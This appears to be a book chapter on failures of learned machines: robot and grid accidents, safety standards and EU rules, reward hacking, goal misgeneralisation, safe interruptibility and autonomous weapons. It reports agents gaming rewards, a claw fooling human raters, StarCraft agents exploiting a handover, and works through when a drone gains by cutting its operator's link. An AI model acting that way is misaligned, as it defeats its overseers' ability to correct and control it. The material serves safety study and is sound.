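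Police rejected this explanation a day later. In *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press report, Kim writes that the local head of investigations said the robot was not an advanced, AI-powered machine and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another officer, who didn't want to be named, said this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box." He said the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably set off the arm.

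If he is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the arm went to pick it up. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the robot could detect the man holding the box. In that case, the failure was that a person could stand within the arm's reach while it had power. Police leaned towards human error, but a gate switch or a separate sensor for people might have made the same error harmless.

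The explanation comes from one unnamed officer two days after the death, when police were still checking the machine for defects. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carried the same police statements, so it adds no independent confirmation. None of these reports identifies the type of sensor, which matters because a simple light beam would respond to a man's body as readily as to a box, while a camera that looks for the shape of a box might not. We can say with some confidence that a box-handling robot crushed a man who was carrying a box, and that police did not consider the robot an AI system.

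### How much distance a robot needs

A robot that works near people without a fence can stop when someone comes too close. How close is too close depends on how far the person and the robot will move before the robot has stopped:

protective distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + stopping distance + allowances

The reaction time runs from when the person crosses the boundary to when the brakes engage, and includes taking the picture, processing it and sending the signal. The person keeps walking until the robot is at rest, so her speed counts during both the reaction time and the braking time. The robot moves at full speed only during the reaction time, and the stopping distance covers its movement while braking. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach past the boundary before the sensor registers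 it.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that safety standards usually assume, and the arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. Before allowances,

distance = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

A slower detector makes this distance larger. Engineers might want several frames in a row to show a person before the robot stops, to avoid false alarms that halt production. At 20 frames a second, four extra frames take 0.2 seconds, during which both the person and the arm keep moving:

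extra distance = (1.6 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.52 metres

The robot now needs 1.62 metres, nearly 50% more than before. If it still starts braking only when she is 1.1 metres away, the arm can reach her before it comes to rest. The original distance would also be 0.7 metres too short for someone running at 3 metres per second.

All of this assumes that the system detects the person when she crosses the boundary. If it misses her, the reaction time has no upper limit, so no distance is large enough. In the example, she and the arm close the 1.1 metres in about 0.42 seconds, or eight frames. A detector that misses her once will probably miss her again, because a worker crouching behind a pallet looks much the same in every frame. Eight misses in a row are therefore far more likely than if the misses were independent, when a detector that missed 5 per cent of people in each frame would miss her in all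 eight about once in 26 billion tries.

Sanders and colleagues conclude from the amputated fingers in their reports that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual hands and feet, not only whole people. A laser scanner can stop the robot without recognising anything, because it measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. However, it usually scans a flat plane, and an arm can pass above that plane. One sensible arrangement is to use learned vision to slow the robot early and the scanner to make the final stop.

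### The robot standard and the EU's rules for machines

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Poliverso's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written in Blood* explains that the standard has two parts, one for robot manufacturers and one for complete systems and their integration into a workplace. The revision incorporated ISO's separate 2016 guidance on robots that work beside people, including the separation formula and limits on how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. It also added cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who changes a speed limit can invalidate the calculation above.

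The revised standard refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. The change is useful because the same slow, light arm may be safe while it holds a sponge and dangerous while it holds a knife, so nobody can certify the arm as safe for every use.

Safety standards typically call for the circuit that stops a robot to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. Engineers estimate this rate from the failure rates of parts such as relays and from how well the circuit detects its own faults. A neural network can miss a crouching worker even when all its hardware is working, so a low hardware failure rate does not show that the network can be trusted to stop the robot.

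The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess before sale. Four cover familiar hardware, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. If a robot relies on a machine-learning system to detect people and stop, the manufacturer can't certify that system itself.

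The phrase "self-evolving" is hard to interpret. A system that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, because its behaviour may change after the assessor tests it. Most neural networks learn during development and then stay fixed. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the phrase as covering these too, because it thinks the capability matters more than when the system learned it. Intertek would gain business from this broad reading, but outside testing is useful whenever engineers can't determine a system's behaviour from its code, and they can't do this for a fixed network either.

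The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 so that machines no longer fall directly under the Act's technical rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

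These later rules may cover few machines at first. The UK government expects relatively few products to meet the high-risk threshold now, according to its memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). A system counts as high-risk only if the machine already belongs to a category that needs outside assessment and the system either performs a safety function or could endanger people if it failed. Software that only improves speed or checks product quality is exempt.

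### What learned software does in plants and grids

A chemical plant or power station runs on operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. For example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a controller compares it with a target and slightly adjusts a valve. Most controllers follow fixed formulas that engineers can inspect. Learned software usually sits above them, and its influence over the physical process varies.

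Forecasting is the most established use of AI in power grids. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second, so they use machine-learning models to predict demand, wind and sunshine hours or days ahead. If demand is 40,000 megawatts and the forecast was 3 per cent too low, operators have to draw 1,200 megawatts from reserves, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Fault detection is also common. Software that has learned a turbine's normal vibrations can flag a worn bearing before it breaks. It can make the same two kinds of error as a gun detector. A false positive leads to a needless inspection or shutdown, and a false negative leads to a broken turbine. Other programs give advice, such as a furnace temperature, which an operator then accepts or rejects.

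Some AI systems control equipment directly, though this is rarer. In 2018 Google and DeepMind described a system that had moved from advising data-centre staff to running the cooling equipment. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and sent its choice to the local control system. In early 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column in Japan for 35 days. It adjusted valves that experienced staff had previously operated by hand because conventional controllers couldn't manage the task. The trial's success is a good start, but five weeks is probably too short to reveal a dangerous fault that appears once in ten years.

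*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published jointly in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several allied countries, covers accidents as well as attacks. Its concerns include models that become less accurate as a plant changes, outputs that operators can't explain, and staff who lose the skills to run the process themselves. It warns strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions, and it recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. That separation suits forecasting and advice, but a learned controller that moves valves has to send commands into the network, so the protection has to come from limits on what it may do there.

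### How a wrong reading spreads

One bad measurement can pass through several devices that all work correctly. On December 11, 2005, a gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, stuck while the tank was filling. The control room's screens showed a steady level, so nobody stopped the flow. An independent switch should have closed the valves when the tank became too full, but it was not working because staff had not fitted a padlock its test lever needed. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more than 40 people. No learned software was involved, but a learned controller with the same stuck gauge could have made the same mistake.

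On a power grid, the error can move from one place to another, because electricity from a disconnected line shifts at once to the lines that remain. Suppose three parallel lines can carry 1,000 megawatts each. A forecast says that they will carry 1,950 megawatts in total. If one fails, the others will have

1,950 / 2 = 975 megawatts each

and the operator judges the grid safe. Demand turns out higher, and the real flow is 2,100 megawatts. Each line carries only 700, so nothing looks wrong. Then a faulty detector reports a short circuit that isn't there and opens the breaker on one line. The others now have

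2,100 / 2 = 1,050 megawatts each

which is too much. If their automatic protection disconnects them, all three lines are gone, although the forecast was only 7 per cent too low and only one breaker opened by mistake. Real operators would usually notice the higher flow, and equipment can often tolerate a small overload for some minutes, so this is an unlucky case. It does show why a forecast error can stay hidden until something else fails.

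On August 16, 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a high-voltage line, and nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power dropped off the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, traced about 700 megawatts of the loss to a false frequency reading in inverters, the devices that turn a solar panel's output into alternating current. The short circuit briefly distorted the electrical wave, and the inverters' software calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from it. Their settings required them to disconnect immediately at that frequency, so they did. The grid's actual frequency never fell below about 59.9 hertz, close to the normal 60. The remedy was to make the inverters wait before disconnecting, which gives a false reading time to pass but also delays the response to a real drop in frequency.

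In a similar chain of events in July 2024, described by NERC, a series of faults on one power line caused brief dips in voltage, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid almost together. Their protection systems counted the dips and switched to backup power after several in quick succession. As with Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut, each site followed a cautious rule, which caused trouble because so many did so at once.

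### Recorded and projected failures

These recorded incidents all involved conventional automation, as did the largest blackouts. In August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio utility stalled without its operators noticing, and a few power lines that touched trees led to a blackout for about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after a chain of excessive voltages and automatic disconnections, according to an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. Investigators did not attribute either blackout to a learned controller, and no major outage seems to have been traced to one, at least through 2025.

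The scarcity of reported failures is only weak reassurance. Few learned controllers have had direct command of important equipment, so few have had the chance to cause a blackout. Companies also have little reason to publicize a plant shutdown that harmed nobody outside the plant, and an investigator may record a bad forecast as a human planning error.

The electricity company in Arnold and Toner's brief, whose software shut down power plants after simulated data entered its feed, is a projection of this kind of accident. So is the worry that many operators will buy the same forecasting model. Suppose ten regions each misjudge demand by about 100 megawatts. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical total error is

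√10 × 100 ≈ 316 megawatts

If all ten operators use the same model and it errs in the same direction everywhere, their errors add up to 1,000 megawatts. Only measurement can show how similar the errors of real forecasting models are, but operators already share some errors because they rely on the same weather forecasts.

A learned controller could also optimize for a badly chosen objective, even if every sensor reading is correct. For example, it could save energy in a way that wears out the pumps.

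### Safeguards in plants and grids

The most important safeguard is a safety system that doesn't depend on the controller. It has its own sensor, its own simple logic and its own valve or breaker, and it acts whatever the controller commands. Suppose a tank's gauge fails in a way that would cause an overflow once in ten years, and an independent switch fails to act one time in 100. Then

overflows per year = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

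or one in 1,000 years. If the switch takes its reading from the same gauge, it fails whenever the gauge does, and the overflow comes once in ten years. The same is true if somebody has left the switch disabled, as at Buncefield. Replacing the controller with a better one would not make up for the loss.

Hard limits restrict the commands a controller can issue. An engineer might let it set a valve only between 20 and 60 per cent open and move it by no more than 2 percentage points a minute. A badly wrong command then causes a slow drift that staff have time to notice. In Google's cooling system, the learned software discarded actions that broke its safety constraints, and the local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out. Such limits work best when engineers know the dangerous values in advance. They help less when each setting is acceptable alone and only the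 combination is dangerous. A runtime monitor can check for some of these combinations.

Switching off a machine is not always safe. A robot arm that loses power usually stops, but a power station that disconnects to protect its equipment makes the grid's power shortage worse, and a chemical reactor may still need cooling for hours. Plants therefore need a fallback that keeps the process going, normally a conventional controller or a person.

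Manual control shortened a blackout in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers opened breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

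## When the machine pursues the wrong objective

A learned controller can do harm even when all its sensors and safeguards work, either because its developers specified the wrong objective or because it learned a different objective from the one they specified. Most experiments on such failures involve reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error.

### How reinforcement learning works

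In reinforcement learning, a piece of software called an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a number called the reward after each step. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it senses into its next action. At first the actions are nearly random. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

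The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward:

total reward = r_1 + γ × r_2 + γ² × r_3 + ...

Here r_1 is the reward after the first step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

The designers' intentions affect this sum only through the rewards. Suppose the power-line drone that skipped the far side of each pylon earns one point per pylon, and can inspect 40 pylons from one side or 20 from both on one battery charge. Inspecting one side earns 40 points and inspecting both earns 20, so training favours inspecting one side.

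Designers use substitutes for the real goal because the outcome they want is often hard to measure or too rare to learn from. A utility, for example, wants insulators that don't fail, but failures can take years, so it counts photographs of insulators instead. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

### The boat that circled for points

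The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company trained an agent with the game's score as its reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

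The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

OpenAI's account is a short blog post about one game and doesn't give the number of training runs, so it can't show how often this happens. But the cause is clear from the scoring rules. Nothing malfunctioned, and the policy was excellent if judged only by its score.

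DeepMind (2020) classed the points for targets as a shaping reward, which pays for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer gives each position a value Φ, such as minus the distance to the finish line in metres, and pays for the change in that value:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

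If γ is 1, the boat earns a point for every metre of progress and loses a point for every metre it goes back. A full circle ends where it began, so it earns nothing. This reward would have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon, but it requires a good measure of progress, which is easier to define for a racetrack than for a chemical plant.

OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might also have prevented the circling. Such feedback can help, but people can misjudge what they see. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched pairs of short video clips of a robot claw and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

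Sometimes the reward is sound but the simulation has a flaw. In a game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues describe, agents removed ramps from the playing area by pushing them through the walls, which the simulator's physics should not have allowed. In another experiment, agents learned to win battles in the video game StarCraft II by leaving the area where they had control. The game's own software, a fairly good player, then took over their troops. The researchers saw the reward rise and thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing. A robot with a backup controller could have the same loophole if it keeps earning reward while the backup is in charge.

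### The agents that ran past the coin

An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably.

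The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward during training, so the reward did not favour the intended behaviour, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

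A goal of reaching the end wall would also have explained the agents' behaviour, so the researchers tested them on levels where the character could pass through that wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Goal" here describes what the agent does, and the experiment doesn't show that its network contains anything like a stated aim.

A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since a character that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. The paper suggests that the first agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava, not because it looked for the coin.

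The written reward can help engineers tell the two kinds of failure apart. The boat earned a high reward while it circled, whereas the CoinRun agents earned little once the coin had moved. If a machine misbehaves and the written reward is high, the reward needs correcting. If the reward is low although the machine is acting competently, a new reward formula won't help much, and engineers need to add training situations in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the accidental one lead to different actions.

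An agent may not need many varied training examples to learn the right objective. When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiment were much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

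A later study was less encouraging. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze tasks, such as finding cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In two of the tasks, standard training produced the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals required different behaviour in about 10 per cent of the levels. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to produce the right goal.

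They also tried having a second program choose the training levels. It looked for levels with high regret:

regret = best possible reward − reward the agent earned

An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the program gives it more of those levels. The most advanced version worked even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. However, it calculated the best possible reward for each maze exactly, which is seldom possible for a real task. When the program had to estimate that reward, it did worse than standard training on one of the tasks.

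A physical machine could fail in the same way. If all the landing pads in a delivery drone's training were on grass, the drone could learn to land on grass rather than on pads. Shaya's radar network failed similarly when it learned features of the ground along with those of the vehicles.

### Evidence from robots

Most of the evidence from robots comes from simulations. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a policy for a simulated humanoid and removed a penalty for turning the waist, because he had taken it from the settings for a robot with differently built hips. The robot then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. Bora corrected this by giving the waist a target angle to follow. The twisted version fell in 2.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for the corrected version, and its logged reward was higher, at 27.4 compared with 25.7, so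 anyone who looked only at the logs would have chosen it.

The robot also crept forward when it was supposed to stand still. For a command to stand still, the reward for matching the commanded speed was

reward = e^(−v² / 0.25)

where v is the speed in metres per second. This gives 1 for standing still, 0.99 for drifting at 0.05 metres per second and 0.85 for drifting at 0.2. Creeping costs almost nothing, so even a slight advantage, such as better balance, makes it worthwhile. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed. Halving a slow drift halves this penalty but cuts the loss under the original formula to about a quarter, so the new penalty still matters at low speeds. The drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

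Another error was in the test that decided when to make training harder. The robot was supposed to lift one leg, and the exercise became more demanding whenever the average error over ten joints was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). The hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, for roughly 30 per cent of the movement. Its contribution to the average was only

1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

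The robot was supposed to lift a foot, but it kept both on the floor and still passed every check. A rule against falling didn't help, because the robot could avoid falling by standing still. Bora recommends testing the largest error instead of the average, and checking directly that the foot has left the ground.

These results come from one researcher and one continuous training run, all in simulation, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are. They suggest that a developer has to measure performance on the real task separately from the reward.

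*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested how a simulated robot arm learns to exploit a flaw in its reward. The arm earned reward for reaching a target, but it could also tamper with the reward by holding its hand in a particular region. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this, and a standard algorithm typically discovered it only when the target was inside the region. In a second test, the researchers simulated a faulty sensor that added reward for hard impacts at speed, and the policy did worse at its real task.

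Measured examples from drones and industrial controllers are harder to find. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a drone that is rewarded for providing coverage and hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low, but this example does not come from an experiment.

### The Air Force drone that never was

The most famous story about a machine with the wrong objective is hypothetical, though many people took it as fact. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what he called a simulated test. A drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missiles, and a human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go". Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes his account from the society's blog. In that account, training had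 taught the drone that destroying the missiles was preferred, and the operator's refusals got in the way, so it "attacked the operator in the simulation". The trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's commands.

The story spread quickly on social media, and on June 2 the society added a correction to its blog. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023) reports that Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, though he called the outcome plausible. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way.

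Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that any such simulation had taken place and said Hamilton's comments were probably taken out of context, according to Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his original words, which included "We trained the system". His own explanation, that he misspoke, fits them better. Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from, according to its article *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023).

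The story is therefore no evidence that any drone has behaved like this, even in a simulation. Simple arithmetic helps show whether one could.

### When it pays to cut the link

Suppose a simulated drone earns 10 points for each target it destroys. It finds 10 targets, and the operator vetoes 4 of them. The drone can obey, or it can cut the radio link at the start and destroy all 10, for which it loses some points as a penalty. Then

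obeying = 6 × 10 = 60

cutting the link = 10 × 10 − penalty = 100 − penalty

Cutting the link earns more if the penalty is below 40. More generally, it pays if

penalty < points per target × number of vetoes

A penalty of 50 is thus large enough if the operator vetoes 4 targets per mission, but too small if she vetoes 6. It also covers only the actions that the designers thought of. In Hamilton's story, the drone lost points for killing the operator but apparently none for destroying the tower, so destroying it still earned the full 100. The drone can act against the operator without any hostility towards her, because its total is higher without her.

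Whatever the sum, the drone can cut the link only if one of its available actions does so. A drone that can only steer its camera and propose targets has no such action.

Training must also have tried that action, as the simulated robot arm illustrates. Suppose a random sequence of actions cuts the link in one training flight out of 10,000. Over 1,000 flights, the probability that it ever happens is

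1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10 per cent

A drone that cuts its radio link in one of every 10,000 simulated flights will do so about 100 times in a million flights, which may be enough for the algorithm to learn from. If the simulator has no radio link, training can't teach the drone to cut it.

For the drone to gain by cutting the link, vetoes must also reduce its reward. If it earned 10 points for each veto it obeyed, it would get the full 100 by obeying and gain nothing by cutting the link. But this could create a new loophole, because the drone might select school buses as targets to earn points from the vetoes.

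Finally, the drone must be able to fire without the link to its operator. If it needs a "go" for every target, cutting the link means it can't strike any targets and receives a penalty. The operator of Hamilton's drone gave the final "go/no go", so destroying the tower makes sense only if the drone treated silence as permission. Requiring approval for each strike would remove this incentive, though a drone that could forge approval would have an incentive to do so.

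Even a sufficient penalty doesn't rule out bad behaviour, because training may stop before it finds the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows this with a small grid in which an agent should avoid a pit. Its calculations show that falling into the nearest pit becomes the best policy once the reward for doing so exceeds 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to seek the pit in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, avoiding the pit was still the best policy, but poorly trained agents headed for it as a shortcut. The two failures look the same from outside, but the first requires a corrected reward and the second requires better training.

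### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

It may be better to stop vetoes from affecting what the drone learns than to balance penalties. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how people can interrupt a learning machine repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Newspapers called this work a "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several machines that learn together, objects that the button is easy to install and that the hard part is training a machine that doesn't learn to keep people away from it.

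Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in, which earns it nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out,

average reward outside = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns from the interruptions to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

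Their solution is to treat an interruption as something that temporarily overrides the robot's actions, and to have the robot learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some algorithms already do this. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as

reward + γ × value of the best next action

A similar method called Sarsa uses

reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

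If someone shuts the robot down outside, its best next action would still have been to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning uses that value, while Sarsa includes the shutdowns and gets an average of 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can be interrupted safely in this sense and that Sarsa can't. They also showed how to repair Sarsa. Whenever someone interrupts the robot, the calculation should use an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen.

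Applied to the drone, this removes the incentive to cut the link. A learner that disregards future vetoes assigns 100 points to obeying and 100 minus the penalty to cutting the link, so any penalty makes cutting the link the worse choice. This works only if the veto overrides the drone's actions rather than deducting points.

The proof has demanding conditions. The machine must be able to get from any situation to any other, so the proof does not cover a machine that a crash could destroy. It must also keep trying every action in every situation, so the stop command has to fail occasionally during training, though less and less often. This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable with a live weapon. The guarantee applies only in the long run and assumes that the reward is correct.

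Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated values. The proof therefore doesn't cover PPO, an algorithm of this general type that developers commonly use to train robots. Bora's humanoid and Langosco's CoinRun agents both used PPO.

### Which narrow systems could do this

A fixed image classifier could not behave like Hamilton's drone, because it has no policy that could earn more reward by changing what happens next. It can learn a misleading shortcut, as Shaya's network did, but it can't act to protect that shortcut. The gun detector at Kenwood and a robot arm that repeats stored movements couldn't behave like the drone either.

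Software that searches for the best plan can exploit a badly written objective even if it uses no machine learning. A route planner that considers only travel time will send a lorry down a narrow street past a school to save ten seconds. Reinforcement learning can also find loopholes that the designers never considered, so learned controllers for drones, legged robots and industrial equipment are the most exposed. A controller that stops learning after training won't discover new loopholes in use, but it will keep exploiting those it has already found.

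A system needs much more than a bad reward to resist its operator. A cooling controller that can only adjust pumps and valves may wear out the pumps, but it cannot block a human command. An armed drone would be more likely to resist if its developers trained it in a simulator that included the operator, the radio link and the means to attack either. A narrow policy normally has to come across such an attack in training, though a general-purpose model might work it out without practice.

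There appears to be no public record of a fielded narrow system that learned to resist its operator. The 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected include one in which an automated search for a circuit that would generate a steady signal produced a physical circuit that exploited its surroundings in the laboratory. But they were looking for surprising research results, not accidents in the field, so their collection provides little evidence about whether such accidents have happened. Investigators of the Uber, Cruise and Amazon crashes found other causes, such as discarded tracking data and false altitude readings. Milder reward errors could easily go unnoticed, because investigators who don't examine how developers trained a controller may record its behaviour as an ordinary malfunction.

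## Weapons that choose their own targets

An armed drone that picks its target after losing contact with its operator can follow every instruction and still kill people the operator never meant to harm. Warships have carried guns that select incoming missiles as targets for decades, but software that looks for targets on the ground, where civilians live, is new. In July 2026, a Russian drone with such software reportedly killed three civilians in Ukraine.

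### From launch to strike

An attack drone may carry a camera and a small computer but no radio. Before launch, its operators load a route, pictures of the ground along it and a target profile, which describes what to attack. If the drone uses a learned classifier, the profile may be just a label such as "tank" and a confidence threshold. In flight, the computer works out the drone's position by comparing the camera's view with the stored pictures, so jamming satellite navigation doesn't stop it.

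The drone starts to search near the end of its route. The classifier scores the objects in view, and if several pass the threshold, a rule picks one, perhaps the nearest or the one with the highest score. The drone then locks on, tracking the object from frame to frame and steering to keep it in the middle of the picture until the drone hits something and explodes.

People make all their decisions before launch, and the scene can change before the strike. A drone that flies 30 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 minutes, or 1,080 seconds. In that time a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers

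1.4 × 1,080 ≈ 1,500 metres

so even an operator with a perfect picture of the area at launch couldn't know who would be standing there when the drone arrived.

Armies normally involve many people and several checks in choosing a target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study from the University of Exeter, describes the procedure in NATO's doctrine. Staff find a possible target, describe it, check the intelligence about it, ask whether attacking it would be lawful, and rank it against others. Before firing, the crew must confirm that they have found the target their superiors approved. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, staff go through the same questions faster and less formally.

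An autonomous weapon takes over only the last few of these steps. Sari concludes that target selection is never wholly automatic, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because people have already chosen the category of target. The usual definitions depend on whether a weapon can "select" targets without human intervention, so it matters whether selecting includes choosing the category. If it does, no existing weapon selects targets alone, but if selecting means only finding a particular tank, quite old weapons do.

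### Three levels of autonomy

The least autonomous of these weapons lock on to a target that a person chose. A pilot picks out a lorry on her screen, and the software follows it for the last stretch of the flight, when jamming often cuts her link. Both sides in Ukraine use this widely. It can go wrong if the tracker jumps from the lorry to a car beside it, or if a child runs up after the link has gone. But the pilot has at least seen the actual lorry and its surroundings a few seconds earlier.

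Other weapons search an area for a category of target. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, uses radar to find and shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar transmitter and then dives into it, has also existed for decades. Both look for targets that are nearly always military, and Phalanx mostly operates at sea, where there are few civilians. But a Harpy cannot tell whether a transmitter is beside a school. Weapons that search the ground with a camera and a learned classifier are still experimental.

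The ground is harder for the same reason that a railway station is hard for a gun detector. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles, and a classifier recognises 90 per cent of the tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of the rest for tanks. Then

tanks recognised = 10 × 0.9 = 9

other vehicles taken for tanks = 990 × 0.02 ≈ 20

share of candidates that are tanks = 9 / 29 ≈ 31 per cent

A drone that attacked one of these candidates at random would hit the wrong vehicle about two times in three. If half of the 1,000 vehicles on a stretch of front were tanks, the same classifier would flag 450 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so 98 per cent of the candidates would be tanks. The operators' choice of area can therefore matter more than the quality of the classifier. Snow, an unfamiliar lorry or a decoy would make both figures worse.

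The most autonomous weapons choose which people to attack. Recognising a human figure is one of the easier tasks in computer vision, but the main difficulty is deciding which people a soldier may lawfully attack. The public evidence for such weapons consists of reported tests, and nobody has shown that any army uses them routinely.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to travel to a particular petrol station. The fullest account is a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that the drone chose its exact target itself once it got close. The target was most likely a propane tank, because the drone's makers had trained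 its software to recognise such tanks and steer into them.

The drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching a target. The blast killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

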